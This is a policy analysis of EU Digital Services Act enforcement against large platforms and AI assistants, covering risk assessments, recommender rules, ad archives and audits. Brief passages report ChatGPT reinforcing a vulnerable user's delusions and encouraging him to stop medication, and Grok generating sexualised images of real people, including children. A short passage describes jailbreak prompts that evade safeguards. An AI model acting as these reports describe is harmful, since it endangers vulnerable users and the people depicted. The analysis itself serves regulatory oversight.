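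In the same summer as its July finding against Meta, the Commission also issued a preliminary finding against TikTok over the protection of minors, fined AliExpress and designated ChatGPT. MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) lists the features in the table. *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll, and that a fine could reach $12 billion. Disabling these features would go much further than adding an optional break reminder.

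The November finding is the most useful for judging a risk assessment. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* explains that the finding covers both the assessment of the risk and the safeguards. According to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, officials called it their first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. The February finding already covered personalised recommendations, but the November case concerns which videos the system selects. The Commission accepted that TikTok had identified some of the problems itself, but objected that it had not analysed them properly or set appropriate safeguards.

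The Commission also opened a case about whether outsiders had manipulated TikTok's recommender system during Romania's 2024 presidential election, which the country's constitutional court annulled after claims that TikTok had amplified one candidate's content. TikTok's risk assessment had eight pages on elections and civic discourse, according to the digital rights group EFF. CFG reports that under the Commission's scrutiny, TikTok improved its labelling of political content, added 120 experts on manipulation and opened an information centre about the election. These changes came after the annulled election, and there is no evidence of how much they reduced manipulation.

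The TikTok Lite case took less than four months from its opening to the binding commitment. The Commission opened its wider investigations of TikTok and Meta in February and May 2024, and took about two years or more to reach preliminary findings. The Lite case was simpler in that TikTok had not carried out an assessment before the launch, whereas in the wider cases the Commission has to show that an existing assessment is inadequate.

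### How companies have replied

TikTok rejects the findings about its feed. It called the February description of its platform "categorically false and entirely meritless" and, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026), called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate". Companies can reasonably object that a preliminary finding is only one side's argument, but TikTok could answer much of the criticism by publishing measurements of repeated exposure.

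Slaughter and May objects more broadly that Articles 34 and 35 ask a company to explain why its service is dangerous, then let the Commission decide whether it has done enough. The firm compares this to self-incrimination and argues that lawmakers or regulators should at least define the risks clearly. Google makes the point more mildly, writing that it designed its method "absent regulatory guidance".

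The complaint about guidance has some merit. The Board has not yet named any best practices, and although the Commission issued guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, these do not cover how to score a risk. The self-incrimination argument is weaker, because companies in other industries routinely have to report the dangers of their products. Companies do have an incentive to be vague, though, because a frank description of a design risk gives the Commission material for a case, while a vague report may attract less attention. The Commission could reduce this incentive by treating a missing analysis more severely than a frank account of a problem that the company is trying to fix.

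### What a newly designated service can learn

The most basic lesson is to measure the harm a safeguard is meant to reduce. TikTok would count runs of similar videos, and OpenAI might count how often ChatGPT leaves a political party out of an answer about fuel tax. Each measurement also needs a baseline, meaning a figure from before the safeguard or from a group of users without it. OpenAI can collect baselines before its extra duties begin, and reconstructing them later would be much harder.

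The sample has to be large enough to detect a change. Suppose that one version of an assistant leaves out a small party in 10% of its answers and the next version does so in 13%. If a tester collects *n* independent answers from each version, the margin of error for the difference at the usual 95% level is about

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / *n* + 0.13 × 0.87 / *n*).

With 100 answers from each version, the margin is almost nine percentage points, so the test would probably miss the change. With 1,000 answers it is just under three points, which is barely enough. The tester would need that many answers from each version in every language where the company wants to detect a problem.

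Common metrics would let regulators compare companies. In its 2025 review, the Knight-Georgetown Institute argues that consistent and reliable metrics would considerably strengthen both risk assessment and mitigation. A single metric can't cover feeds, search engines and assistants, because a feed gives no answer to check and an assistant doesn't show a series of videos. Regulators could more realistically use the same test for similar services, such as one set of election questions for Google Search and Bing and another for all large assistants. They should change some of the questions each year so that companies can't improve only on the ones they know.

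TikTok Lite shows the value of assessing a feature before launch, when a company can still easily change or drop it. The Commission can also enforce this duty quickly, as long as it is clear which launches need an assessment. The DSA does not define the "critical impact" that triggers the duty. A programme that paid people to keep watching was a fairly clear case, but a company that updates its model every few weeks will find it much harder to know which updates count.

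## Risk assessment of AI features and assistants

OpenAI will follow other companies in assessing an AI product under the DSA. By early 2025, Microsoft, Google and X had added generative AI, software that produces new text or images on request, to designated services. Each company had to decide how far its risk assessments should cover the new features, and their decisions differed greatly.

### The Commission's questions in 2024

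The Commission took an early interest in AI answers because the European Parliament elections were due in June 2024. That March it asked eight services, including Bing, Google Search, TikTok and X, how they were handling the effect of generative AI on elections. It also issued election guidelines that spring, which, according to Çetin and colleagues, treated both the creation and the spread of AI content as sources of systemic risk. A company therefore had a risk to assess whether its own software wrote a false claim about fuel tax or its users posted one.

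The guidelines suggested watermarks, which identify content as AI-made, and assessments of the effect on fundamental rights. A watermark can help someone who comes across a fake video of a party leader in a feed. It helps much less when a voter asks Copilot about fuel tax, because the voter already knows that an AI wrote the answer but doesn't know whether it is right.

Microsoft's first reply did not satisfy the Commission, which sent a legally binding request in May for internal documents and data that the company had not disclosed. EUbusiness reports that the Commission suspected Bing of breaching the DSA over three risks: "hallucinations" (false statements that an AI system makes up), viral deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), and automated manipulation that could mislead voters. Microsoft's replies are not public and the Commission has not opened formal proceedings against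 Bing, so outsiders cannot tell whether the replies removed its suspicion.

### Copilot's safeguards, and its move out of Bing

Microsoft described Copilot's safeguards in Bing's 2024 risk assessment. As Çetin and colleagues summarise it, OpenAI had "red-teamed" the underlying model (testers deliberately attacked it to find weaknesses), and Microsoft had done the same with the finished product. Microsoft also used classifiers (software that sorts prompts and answers into categories), filters, lists of blocked terms, and a "meta-prompt", a set of standing instructions the model receives along with each user's question.

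A list of safeguards does not show how often Copilot still misleads voters. Safeguards can also change between yearly reports, as Copilot's refusals to answer election questions did in 2024. Microsoft could not control every safeguard, since OpenAI trained the model and decided most of its basic behaviour. The DSA still placed the whole duty on Microsoft, because only Bing was in the strictest tier.

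In Bing's transparency report for the second half of 2024, Microsoft (2025) argued that its AI features do not generally involve "content moderation" as the DSA defines it, because users do not provide the content and Bing does not host it. Microsoft still described its AI safeguards in the report. Its reading of the definition is reasonable, but it means that the standard statistics on removed posts have no real equivalent for AI answers. The duty to assess risks still applies, because it covers the design and functioning of the service.

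According to a footnote in the same report, Microsoft launched a separate consumer service called Microsoft Copilot on 1 October 2024, and the figures for Copilot in Bing stop the day before. Bing kept some AI search features, but within five months of the Commission's binding request the conversational product was no longer part of the designated service. The Commission's list of designated services has no separate entry for Microsoft Copilot.

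This is a clearer example than Gemini of an assistant leaving the strictest tier, since the Gemini app was never in it. But the footnote gives no reason for the split, and Microsoft had an obvious commercial reason for it because it was competing with ChatGPT, which people already used as a separate app. The timing alone does not show that the company wanted to avoid the DSA.

Bing's rating for the risk to elections was "Low" both before and after the split. Its AI products have changed since then. In a later report under the EU's code on disinformation, Microsoft describes a video generator and a feature that lets people upload a picture as a starting point for a new one. Uploads add a risk beyond that of text prompts, because the picture can show a real person.

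### Google's unpublished assessment

Çetin and colleagues found that Google's 2024 report discussed generative AI extensively as a risk but did not mention Gemini, AI Overviews, or the Search Generative Experience, the earlier experimental version of AI Overviews. AI Overviews had not yet reached Europe and the Gemini app is not a designated service, which makes the omissions less suspicious.

Google also prepared a separate assessment of AI Overviews, which the Commission was reviewing in 2025. Google has not published it, so outsiders cannot check whether the company tested summaries of party policies or predicted the effect on publishers. If the assessment includes a forecast, researchers with access to it could compare it with the fall in clicks that Agarwal and Sen measured.

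Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025) gives AI Overviews a separate heading among the year's highlights for Search, in a section that takes up about one of the report's more than 150 pages. Elsewhere, in its general findings, Google treats generative AI mainly as a tool that outsiders use. It notes that the technology's wide availability makes it easier to produce large amounts of content, which affects the risk of scams, misleading information and child sexual abuse material. Google is right to consider this, since such content ends up in its index. But an AI Overview can misstate a party's policy without any outsider doing anything wrong, because the text is Google's own.

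### Grok and X

Grok is a chatbot developed by the company that provides X. According to a Commission press release reprinted by IT-Online, X has been building Grok into the platform since 2024, letting users generate text and images and get background information on posts. Users can also tag Grok under a post and receive a public reply. If someone asks whether a party leader's clip about fuel tax is accurate, everyone reading the thread can see the answer. Grok can therefore write answers as an assistant does, and X's feed can spread them.

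In September 2025 the Commission sent X a request for information that included questions about antisemitic content Grok had posted that summer. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users found that they could get Grok to undress real people in photographs, including children. The scandal led the Commission to open an investigation.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced three million sexualised images of women and children within days, according to LexisNexis. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites the group's figure of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. Even if these estimates are several times too high, the number of images would be very large.

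X limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026. Creatives Unite's *EU Orders X to Preserve Data Amid Sexualised Deepfakes Furore* cites reports that people could still use similar functions elsewhere, including on Grok's own website. Unlike Grok's replies on X, that site is not part of the designated platform. Nobody has shown how many users switched to it, but the case shows that a restriction inside a designated service can leave similar functions available outside it.

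The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a formal investigation, opened on 26 January, into two suspected failures by X. X may not have properly assessed and reduced the risks from Grok, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's physical and mental well-being. It may also have added Grok's functions without first sending the Commission a report assessing how they would affect the platform's risks. The Commission also extended an investigation it opened in 2023 to cover X's switch to a recommender system based on Grok.

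Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. The omission counts against X mainly in the later two, because the first was due in 2023, before X had built Grok into the platform in the ways the Commission describes. To protect children, X concentrated on checking users' ages and controlling minors' access to the platform, and it classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". This approach overlooked children who had never used X but whose photographs its users could upload.

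Arguing that Grok is a separate product would not help X. Vergnolle examined the corporate and technical links between the two, found three variants of Grok, and concluded that it is either part of X's service or a "related system". Article 34 covers both. It is harder to say which launch should have triggered the extra assessment, because Grok arrived in stages. A chatbot that explains posts is much less dangerous than one that edits photographs of strangers. If only the first stage counted, a company could launch something harmless and add the risky functions later. The Commission can prevent this by treating each major new function as a separate launch.

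The Commission promised in January to investigate "as a matter of priority". By early December 2026 it had not announced preliminary findings, and Vergnolle was treating the outcome as an open question. The TikTok Lite case, which also concerned a launch without a prior assessment, ended much sooner, but TikTok had suspended its programme almost immediately, whereas X first responded by putting the image tools behind a subscription.

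Vergnolle fears that if the Commission cannot enforce the rules against such clearly illegal content, it will do no better with disinformation or addictive design. This is a fair concern, and the delay is hard to explain. The Commission can settle the question of the missing assessment without judging millions of images. It has to establish whether the launch required a report and whether X wrote one beforehand.

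### What ChatGPT's first assessment has to cover

OpenAI will have to assess the risks from ChatGPT's design, functioning and use, and from any related systems. Vermeulen and Lemoine would include everything from the model's training data to how it ranks its output. They also point out that the DSA treats harm to media pluralism as a risk in its own right, so OpenAI should examine how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers' visibility. The assessment should also cover OpenAI's new advertising system. The Grok case may help settle how much of ordinary chat OpenAI has to include, because the Commission may have to explain in that case what counts as a related system.

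A preliminary finding against Meta on 3 December 2026 shows how specific the Commission expects an assessment to be. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) criticises Meta for not sufficiently assessing tactics that scammers use repeatedly in advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, such as AI-generated videos or images of public figures who appear to recommend an investment. It also notes that the risk stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four yearly assessments. Meta can still contest the finding. But if the Commission applies the same standard to OpenAI, a general warning that bad actors may manipulate ChatGPT's sources will not be enough. OpenAI would have to test known tactics, such as planting pages on subjects that reliable news organisations have barely covered.

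Inherent risk is easier to measure for an assistant than for a feed. OpenAI can put the same questions to ChatGPT in a laboratory with its filters off to measure inherent risk and on to measure residual risk, without harming anyone. TikTok cannot easily find out how its feed would affect teenagers without safeguards, because it would have to expose real teenagers to that feed.

The table suggests one or two quantities for each of the DSA's four risk groups.

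| Risk group | Quantity to measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal content | Unlawful-help rate | Share of requests for illegal content or instructions that the assistant fulfils |
| Fundamental rights | Language gap and source concentration | Difference in error rates between languages; share of citations that go to the ten most-cited publishers |
| Civic discourse, elections and public security | Wrong-answer and omission rates | Share of election questions answered wrongly; share of party comparisons that leave out a party standing for election |
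| Health, minors, well-being and gender-based violence | Unsafe-response rate | Share of conversations disclosing self-harm in which the assistant encourages it or fails to point to help |

### Illegal requests and fundamental rights

Plain requests for illegal content are too easy a test of an assistant's safeguards. Lorente and Gardhouse describe "jailbreaks", prompts that get around these safeguards by rephrasing a request, presenting it as role-play or hiding it inside other instructions. Researchers have shown that software can generate such prompts automatically, so a company could run thousands of them after each model update. Companies should report the refusal rate together with the number of such requests that users make. For example, the figure of three million Grok images shows the scale of the harm but not what share of requests Grok refused.

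Some evidence already exists on fundamental rights. When asked questions in Chinese, ChatGPT often searched only in English, and AI services in Latvia cited sources from hostile states far more often in Russian than in Latvian. Both results suggest that an average across all languages would hide large differences, though neither measures an error rate. Outside researchers can also study source concentration. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch is using its vetted-researcher access to study whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking clicks from news sites.

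### Wrong answers about elections

A wrong-answer rate on its own can make a cautious assistant look accurate. Suppose that two assistants each receive 100 questions about an election:

| | Right | Wrong | Refused | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 90 | 10 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| Assistant B | 45 | 5 | 50 | 5% | 10% |

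Assistant B's answers are just as unreliable as A's, and it helps half as many voters, but it appears twice as safe if the company counts all questions. A company should therefore report refusals separately. It should also publish the answer key, because a party's position on fuel tax may depend on which document the tester uses, although the date of an election is easy to check.

Omissions need their own test because every sentence in an incomplete answer can be true. Before the Netherlands' election in October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority ran a similar test by asking four chatbots for voting advice. In more than 56% of cases, one of the same two parties came first, whatever the user's question. An assistant could do well on Greene and Shapiro's propaganda test and still rarely mention small parties.

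### Conversations about self-harm

Self-harm risk is harder to test for because dangerous conversations are rare and some are very long. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a New York Times investigation of a vulnerable user whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. It encouraged him to stop taking prescribed medication and to use more ketamine, and a prolonged crisis followed. A test that sends one message and grades one reply would miss a failure that develops over weeks.

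In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also reported that its updated model behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose the conversations and defined the intended behaviour, and because it picked hard cases, 9% is not the failure rate in everyday use. Even so, these figures measure the harm much more directly than a list of safeguards does.

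If a company runs *n* independent tests and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the usual 95% confidence level, because a higher rate would very probably have produced at least one failure. With 1,000 tests, the limit is 0.3%. If 100 million Europeans used ChatGPT each week, OpenAI's estimate would imply that 150,000 of them show signs of suicidal planning, and a 0.3% failure rate would affect 450 of those people.

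Testing the model alone is also not enough, because the application around it provides part of the protection. On Verfassungsblog, Bassini and Palumbo suggest that a chatbot could show warnings, interrupt the conversation or contact emergency services. Each of these measures depends on software that detects people at risk, and such software makes mistakes. If it caught 90% of people at risk and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, then among a million users, 1,500 of them at risk, it would correctly flag 1,350 people and wrongly flag almost 10,000.

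Showing a helpline number to every flagged user would do little harm, but contacting emergency services for all of them would invade the privacy of thousands of people who were in no danger. OpenAI should publish the false-alarm rate as well as the detection rate, and contact emergency services only in the clearest cases.

### When the first documents are due

OpenAI must complete its first risk assessment by the date its duties begin. The Commission's deadline is January 2027, though The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* puts it at the end of December. When the Commission announced the designation, OpenAI said only that it was preparing to meet the extra requirements, so there is no DSA assessment of ChatGPT to evaluate yet.

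The public will probably see ChatGPT's transparency report before its risk assessment. Article 42 requires a newly designated service to publish one within two months of the start date, which for ChatGPT means around March 2027. Microsoft's (2025) equivalent report on Bing for the first half of 2025 includes sections on the error rates of automated moderation tools and on user numbers in each member state. For ChatGPT, the national figures would show how much voters in a small country such as Latvia rely on it, but the risk assessment is where figures on how often it gives them wrong answers belong.

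## Explaining the ranking, switching off profiling and disclosing advertisements

The public sees risk assessments late, but the DSA also gives users and outsiders some things they can check sooner: an explanation of how a service ranks information (Article 27), a ranking option that doesn't use profiling (Article 38) and an archive of advertisements (Article 39). Lawmakers wrote these duties for services that rank items, but an AI answer is not a ranked list.

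### The definition of a recommender system

Articles 27 and 38 apply only to recommender systems. Article 3(s) defines these as automated systems that suggest or prioritise information, "including as a result of a search initiated by the recipient", or otherwise determine the order or prominence of what a user sees (Council of the EU, 2022).

This definition fits ChatGPT's choice of web pages well. When the voter asks about fuel tax, the software picks a few pages out of dozens and links to them. The definition fits the written answer less well. The order in which ChatGPT names the parties does affect their prominence, but if that were enough, software that tidied up the voter's own letter to a newspaper might also count as a recommender system.

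A bigger obstacle is that Article 3(s) defines a recommender system as one "used by an online platform", and the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. Taken literally, this definition would mean that not even Google Search has a recommender system. But Article 38 expressly binds very large search engines "that use recommender systems", and the literal reading would leave those words with no effect, which courts usually avoid. Under Recital 94, very large search engines should also offer alternatives without profiling, so Article 38 very probably applies to ChatGPT's choice of pages.

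### Explaining the ranking

Article 27 is harder to apply to ChatGPT because it names only online platforms. A platform's terms must explain in plain language which criteria matter most in its recommendations and why. If the platform offers several ways of ranking, users must be able to switch between them at any time, using a control that is easy to reach from where the ranked information appears.

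If the Commission treated the public directory of custom GPTs as a platform, OpenAI would owe users this explanation for the directory, but probably not for ordinary answers. Regulators can still ask how the ranking works, because Article 40 requires very large search engines to explain the design, logic and testing of their algorithms to the Commission or the national coordinator on request.

Experience with feeds suggests that voters would not lose much. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. An honest explanation of ChatGPT's choices would have to mention influences that OpenAI could find only by testing, such as the effect of a page's position, which Chen and Koudas measured. A voter can also ask ChatGPT why it cited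 one manifesto and not another, but ChatGPT writes the reply as new text, which may not match what the software did.

### Feeds without profiling

Companies have met Article 38 in different ways. CheckFirst's *Understanding Your New Rights Under the EU’s Digital Services Act* lists a chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram and a feed of popular videos on TikTok. The Morung Express' *New EU law lets social media users opt out* reports that Facebook's chronological feed contains no "Suggested For You" posts. 9to5Mac reported that Meta said it would offer search results inside its apps based only on the words a user enters. Meta's search option is the closest of these examples to what a search engine could offer.

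Each alternative still favours some accounts over others. A chronological feed shows more from accounts that post often and leaves out parties the voter doesn't follow. A feed of popular videos could easily leave out a small party. Switching off profiling protects the voter's privacy but doesn't guarantee a fuller picture of who wants to cut fuel tax.

The option also has to be usable. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram returned users to the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app or moved to another section. The District Court of Amsterdam ruled in October 2025 that this broke Articles 27 and 38 and caused "choice fatigue" (Fabbri, 2026, *Ineffective by design*). It ordered Meta to remember each user's choice and to put the option where the posts appear.

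Meta made the changes for Dutch users in January 2026, after the election that had made the case urgent. An appeal court upheld the ruling in March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court on procedural grounds. The ruling does not cover users elsewhere in the EU. GFF (2025), a German civil rights organisation, had joined Bits of Freedom and others in a similar complaint about Meta's feeds.

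It is still unclear how many people use these options. In August 2025 the Commission was looking for outside experts to study, among other things, how often users switch to a feed without profiling. Fabbri asks whether people would use better controls if they had them. Teenagers mostly ignored Meta's optional break reminder, which suggests that few would, although people who dislike being profiled have more reason to look for the setting.

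### Memory and the current conversation

A feed can work without using any information about the user. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) explains in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that this is harder for an assistant. She thinks ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations should count as profiling, so letting users switch it off and open a "Temporary Chat", which neither uses nor updates memory, could satisfy Article 38. But if a user mentions an illness, a job or a political opinion, ChatGPT will still use it in later answers within the same conversation.

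Suppose a user who has switched memory off mentions a new diagnosis of type 2 diabetes and asks what to eat for breakfast before a night shift. A few questions later, in the same conversation, the user asks which travel insurance to buy for a week in Spain. Whether the diagnosis can influence the recommendation depends on what counts as profiling.

| What counts as profiling | What the assistant may use | Possible answer about insurance |
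|---|---|---|
| Using details from earlier conversations | Everything in this conversation, including guesses about the user | Policies that cover diabetes, with the cheapest first because the assistant guesses that a night worker earns little |
| Guessing things about the user | Facts the user has stated, but no guesses based on them | Policies that cover diabetes, in an order that does not depend on a guess about income |
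| Using any personal detail from before the question | The insurance question alone | Ordinary policies, some of which may not cover diabetes |

The first reading is the easiest for OpenAI, since the controls already exist. But the DSA takes its definition of profiling from the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which sets no minimum period. A guess about someone's income is a prediction about that person even if the assistant makes it after ten minutes.

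The third reading is closest to Meta's search by typed words, and data protection authorities have given it some support. In draft guidelines, the board that brings those authorities together says a provider should stop processing personal data to profile a user while the option is on (EDPB, 2025). In a factsheet, the board goes further and says the option should not track people's behaviour or personal data (EDPB, 2025).

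If the third reading were applied strictly to an assistant, the user could buy a policy that excludes diabetes and then face a hospital bill in Spain. An assistant that ignored the whole conversation also couldn't understand a follow-up such as "Is there a cheaper one?" It could keep the impersonal parts, but then software would have to analyse what the user said about their health in order to ignore it.

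The second reading is the most sensible of the three, because it prohibits predictions about people while letting the assistant use what they have said. But the user mentioned diabetes to get advice about breakfast and may not expect it to affect a list of insurers. The assistant could say that it has taken the diabetes into account and offer an answer that ignores it. That would put the choice next to the answer, as Recital 94 recommends.

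Outsiders would find it hard to check whether an assistant was guessing. A tester could ask the insurance question many times, both in conversations that mention night shifts and in otherwise identical ones that don't, and compare the policies recommended. Because ChatGPT's sources vary so much between runs, the tester would have to show that the two groups differed by more than the usual variation within each.

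OpenAI's present controls would also fall short of what the Amsterdam court required of Meta. Users manage memory in the settings, away from the answers, and would have to choose Temporary Chat again for each conversation. OpenAI also deletes these chats within 30 days, so users lose the record, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads* (2026).

This standard may not apply to search engines. EDRi (2026) argues in a complaint about YouTube that Article 38's opening words, "In addition to the requirements set out in Article 27", bring in Article 27's rule on easy access. YouTube is a platform, so it has to follow Article 27 anyway. But the phrase could mean only that platforms have both duties, in which case it would not extend the rule to ChatGPT. Article 44 requires the Commission to promote voluntary standards on choice interfaces, which could fill the gap.

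### ChatGPT's advertisements

ChatGPT's European advertisements, which started in 31 countries on 24 August 2026, appear as "sponsored" cards below answers. PPC Land reports that OpenAI chooses them using the topic of the current conversation, the user's general location and the type of device, and will ask users to opt in before it personalises them.

Advertisers can also supply "context hints", which describe the conversations, topics or keywords where their products may be relevant. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, the hints guide matching but are not exact keywords and don't guarantee that an advertisement will appear in a particular conversation.

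When several advertisements are eligible, OpenAI runs an auction that considers both price and relevance. It has not published the formula, but in the textbook version the software multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up. Suppose a luggage shop bids €4 per click with a relevance score of 0.5, and a hotel bids €3 with a score of 0.9. The hotel wins by 2.7 to 2.0 and pays 2.0 ÷ 0.9, or about €2.22 per click. An advertisement can therefore beat a higher bid if a well-written hint raises its relevance score.

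The DSA's definition of an advertisement also refers to online platforms, but Article 39 names very large search engines, so its duty to keep an advertisement archive should apply to OpenAI for the same reason as Article 38. The DSA also bans targeting advertisements by profiling people with sensitive data, such as their health, but TNW's *ChatGPT Ads hits $1B annualised* points out that lawmakers wrote this ban only for platforms. Data protection law still applies, but the DSA's ban may not cover ChatGPT, even though people tell it about their illnesses.

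### Whether the archive must include context hints

For each advertisement, the archive must show the content, the advertiser, who paid for it if that was someone else, the dates it ran and the number of people it reached. It must also show whether the advertiser meant to reach "one or more particular groups of recipients" and, if so, the main parameters used to include or exclude them.

OpenAI could argue, as Olaizola Rosenblat anticipates, that context hints describe conversations and not groups of people. Someone who asks about running shoes may be a runner or buying a present. OpenAI could add that hints don't determine where an advertisement appears, so publishing them could mislead people about who saw the advertisement. Advertisers would probably also object to showing competitors how they find customers.

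On the other hand, people who discuss diabetes with ChatGPT are a group, even if nobody has a list of their names. Under Recital 95, archives should include "both information about targeting criteria and delivery criteria", particularly when advertisements reach vulnerable people. The Commission also considers the archives critical for detecting scams and coordinated information operations, according to Lewis Silkin (2026). Publishing the hints would not expose users, because advertisers write them without seeing anyone's conversations.

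The case for publishing the hints is stronger in Europe than elsewhere because, until OpenAI introduces personalised advertisements there, they are one of the few ways an advertiser can influence who sees its message. An archive without them could list many advertisements as if they were aimed at nobody in particular. The risk of a false impression is a reason to label the hints clearly. OpenAI could also publish the general topics of the conversations in which each advertisement appeared.

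OpenAI's own rules already prevent some of the worst uses. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) rule out advertisements in conversations about a user's sensitive health condition and, outside the United States, insurance advertisements that OpenAI has not approved. The user with diabetes should therefore not see an insurer's advertisement. But the policies do not necessarily bar advertisements from a conversation that mentions a condition only in passing. If someone mentions diabetes once while planning a trip, a hotel advertisement could still appear below the answer.

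If the hotel's hint were "travellers managing a health condition", an archive that left it out would show an ordinary hotel advertisement, with no sign that the hotel was looking for people who were ill. OpenAI says it reviews advertisers, their advertisements, the pages they link to and their placement, but its description of this review doesn't mention hints. The same argument applies to the "Negative Phrases" that some advertisers can enter to keep their advertisements out of certain conversations, since Article 39 also covers exclusion.

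Olaizola Rosenblat wants the Commission to issue guidelines that require OpenAI to disclose context hints. Article 39 allows guidelines on the "structure, organisation and functionalities" of the archives, but OpenAI could argue that this wording does not cover what counts as a parameter. The Commission could avoid that dispute by demanding the hints under its data access powers, but then the public would not see them.

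The archive would be more useful for checking OpenAI's ban on political advertising, which extends to advertisements about taxes. Under the ban, the fuel-tax voter should never see a party's advertisement in ChatGPT, and anyone could search the archive for one that OpenAI had missed. They would have to find it before OpenAI removed it, because once a company removes an advertisement for breaking its rules, Article 39 requires the archive to leave out the content and the advertiser's name and explain the removal instead.

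## Audits of feeds, search results and AI answers

Anyone can search an advertisement archive, but finding out whether a ranking system or an AI assistant serves voters well takes more work. The DSA relies on auditors and independent researchers to do this. Article 37 requires a very large service to pay an outside firm to check its compliance every year. Article 40 gives independent researchers access to data, so they can investigate a service without working for it. The German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung calls the paid checks "second-party" audits and treats the outside researchers as the real third party.

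### The official audit

Zornetta (2026) explains in *Beyond Self-Reporting* that an Article 37 auditor must check every duty in the DSA's chapter on due diligence, from terms of use to risk assessment, and any promises the service has made under voluntary codes of conduct. The audit firm needs technical expertise, must be free of conflicts of interest and may not audit the same service indefinitely. The service must give the firm access to data and premises.

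The auditor then gives an opinion, which can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timeframe for them. The service publishes its response in an "audit implementation report".

The first 19 services published their audits in late 2024. The reports were between 109 and 350 pages long, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*. Albert (2025) notes in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that the large accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 audits.

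### What the opinions found

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the 23 reports published in late 2025 with those of the year before. KPMG found that auditors gave positive opinions on 79% of individual duties, up from 72%, and negative opinions on 6%, down from 11%, but 19 of the 23 services still received a negative opinion overall. KPMG has an interest in making audits look useful, but anyone can check its counts against the published reports.

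Auditors' opinions on the duties for recommender systems were much more favourable in the 2025 reports than in the 2024 reports. The share that were negative fell from between 13% and 25% to zero.

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the main ranking criteria (Article 27(1)) | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Explain which criteria matter most and why (Article 27(2)) | 75% | 25% | 0% |
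| Let users change the ranking option (Article 27(3)) | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Offer an option without profiling (Article 38) | 77% | 18% | 5% |

Most of the remaining comments concerned how clearly services explain the weight of each criterion.

Services did worse on the duties that matter most for a joint regime. Only 32% received a positive opinion on identifying systemic risks and 30% on reducing them. On each duty, auditors gave no conclusion for more than one service in six, because the Commission was investigating several social media platforms.

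Auditors have handled open investigations differently in their overall opinions. X's auditor gave no negative opinion on any single duty in 2025, but still gave a negative opinion overall because of the number of open investigations. Facebook's and Instagram's auditor responded to the same problem by giving no overall opinion. Voters cannot tell from either result whether the feed has improved.

### How the auditors tested recommender systems

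Solarova and colleagues compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors followed an international standard that grew out of financial auditing. Under this standard, they can inspect documents and code, watch staff carry out a procedure, interview managers, ask outsiders for confirmation or repeat a procedure themselves. These methods suit an accounting system that works the same way from month to month, but a recommender system keeps learning from new data, so a check on one day may not describe the feed a month later.

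The four audits tested users' control over recommendations in different ways. EY, which audited YouTube, inspected recommendations before and after changing the settings and concluded that the settings had an effect, but did not report its size. On Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that the option existed and was easy to reach. KPMG, which audited TikTok, wrote that it could not get enough evidence to tell whether the settings had worked throughout the year. Solarova and colleagues note that TikTok received its negative conclusions where the auditor admitted such limits, while YouTube received positive ones for claims without supporting statistics. This gives auditors and their clients a reason to keep quiet about gaps in the evidence.

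Auditors also worked with different definitions, many of which came from the companies. Chapman's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (2025) compared how services interpreted the rule that ranking options must be "directly and easily accessible". For Pinterest, this meant a pop-up that users could reach with one click from where the ranked information appeared. For Snapchat, it was enough that the tools were available to all users. TikTok's definition is redacted. Two services could therefore receive the same audit opinion after meeting different standards.

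The Amsterdam case against Meta shows what this approach can miss. In the first audits, EY found the feed options on Facebook and Instagram accessible, but the court later objected that both apps kept returning users to the profiled feed. A tester who closed and reopened the app would have noticed this. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, thinks EY missed the problem because it had never worked out what Article 38 requires.

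### The auditors' reply

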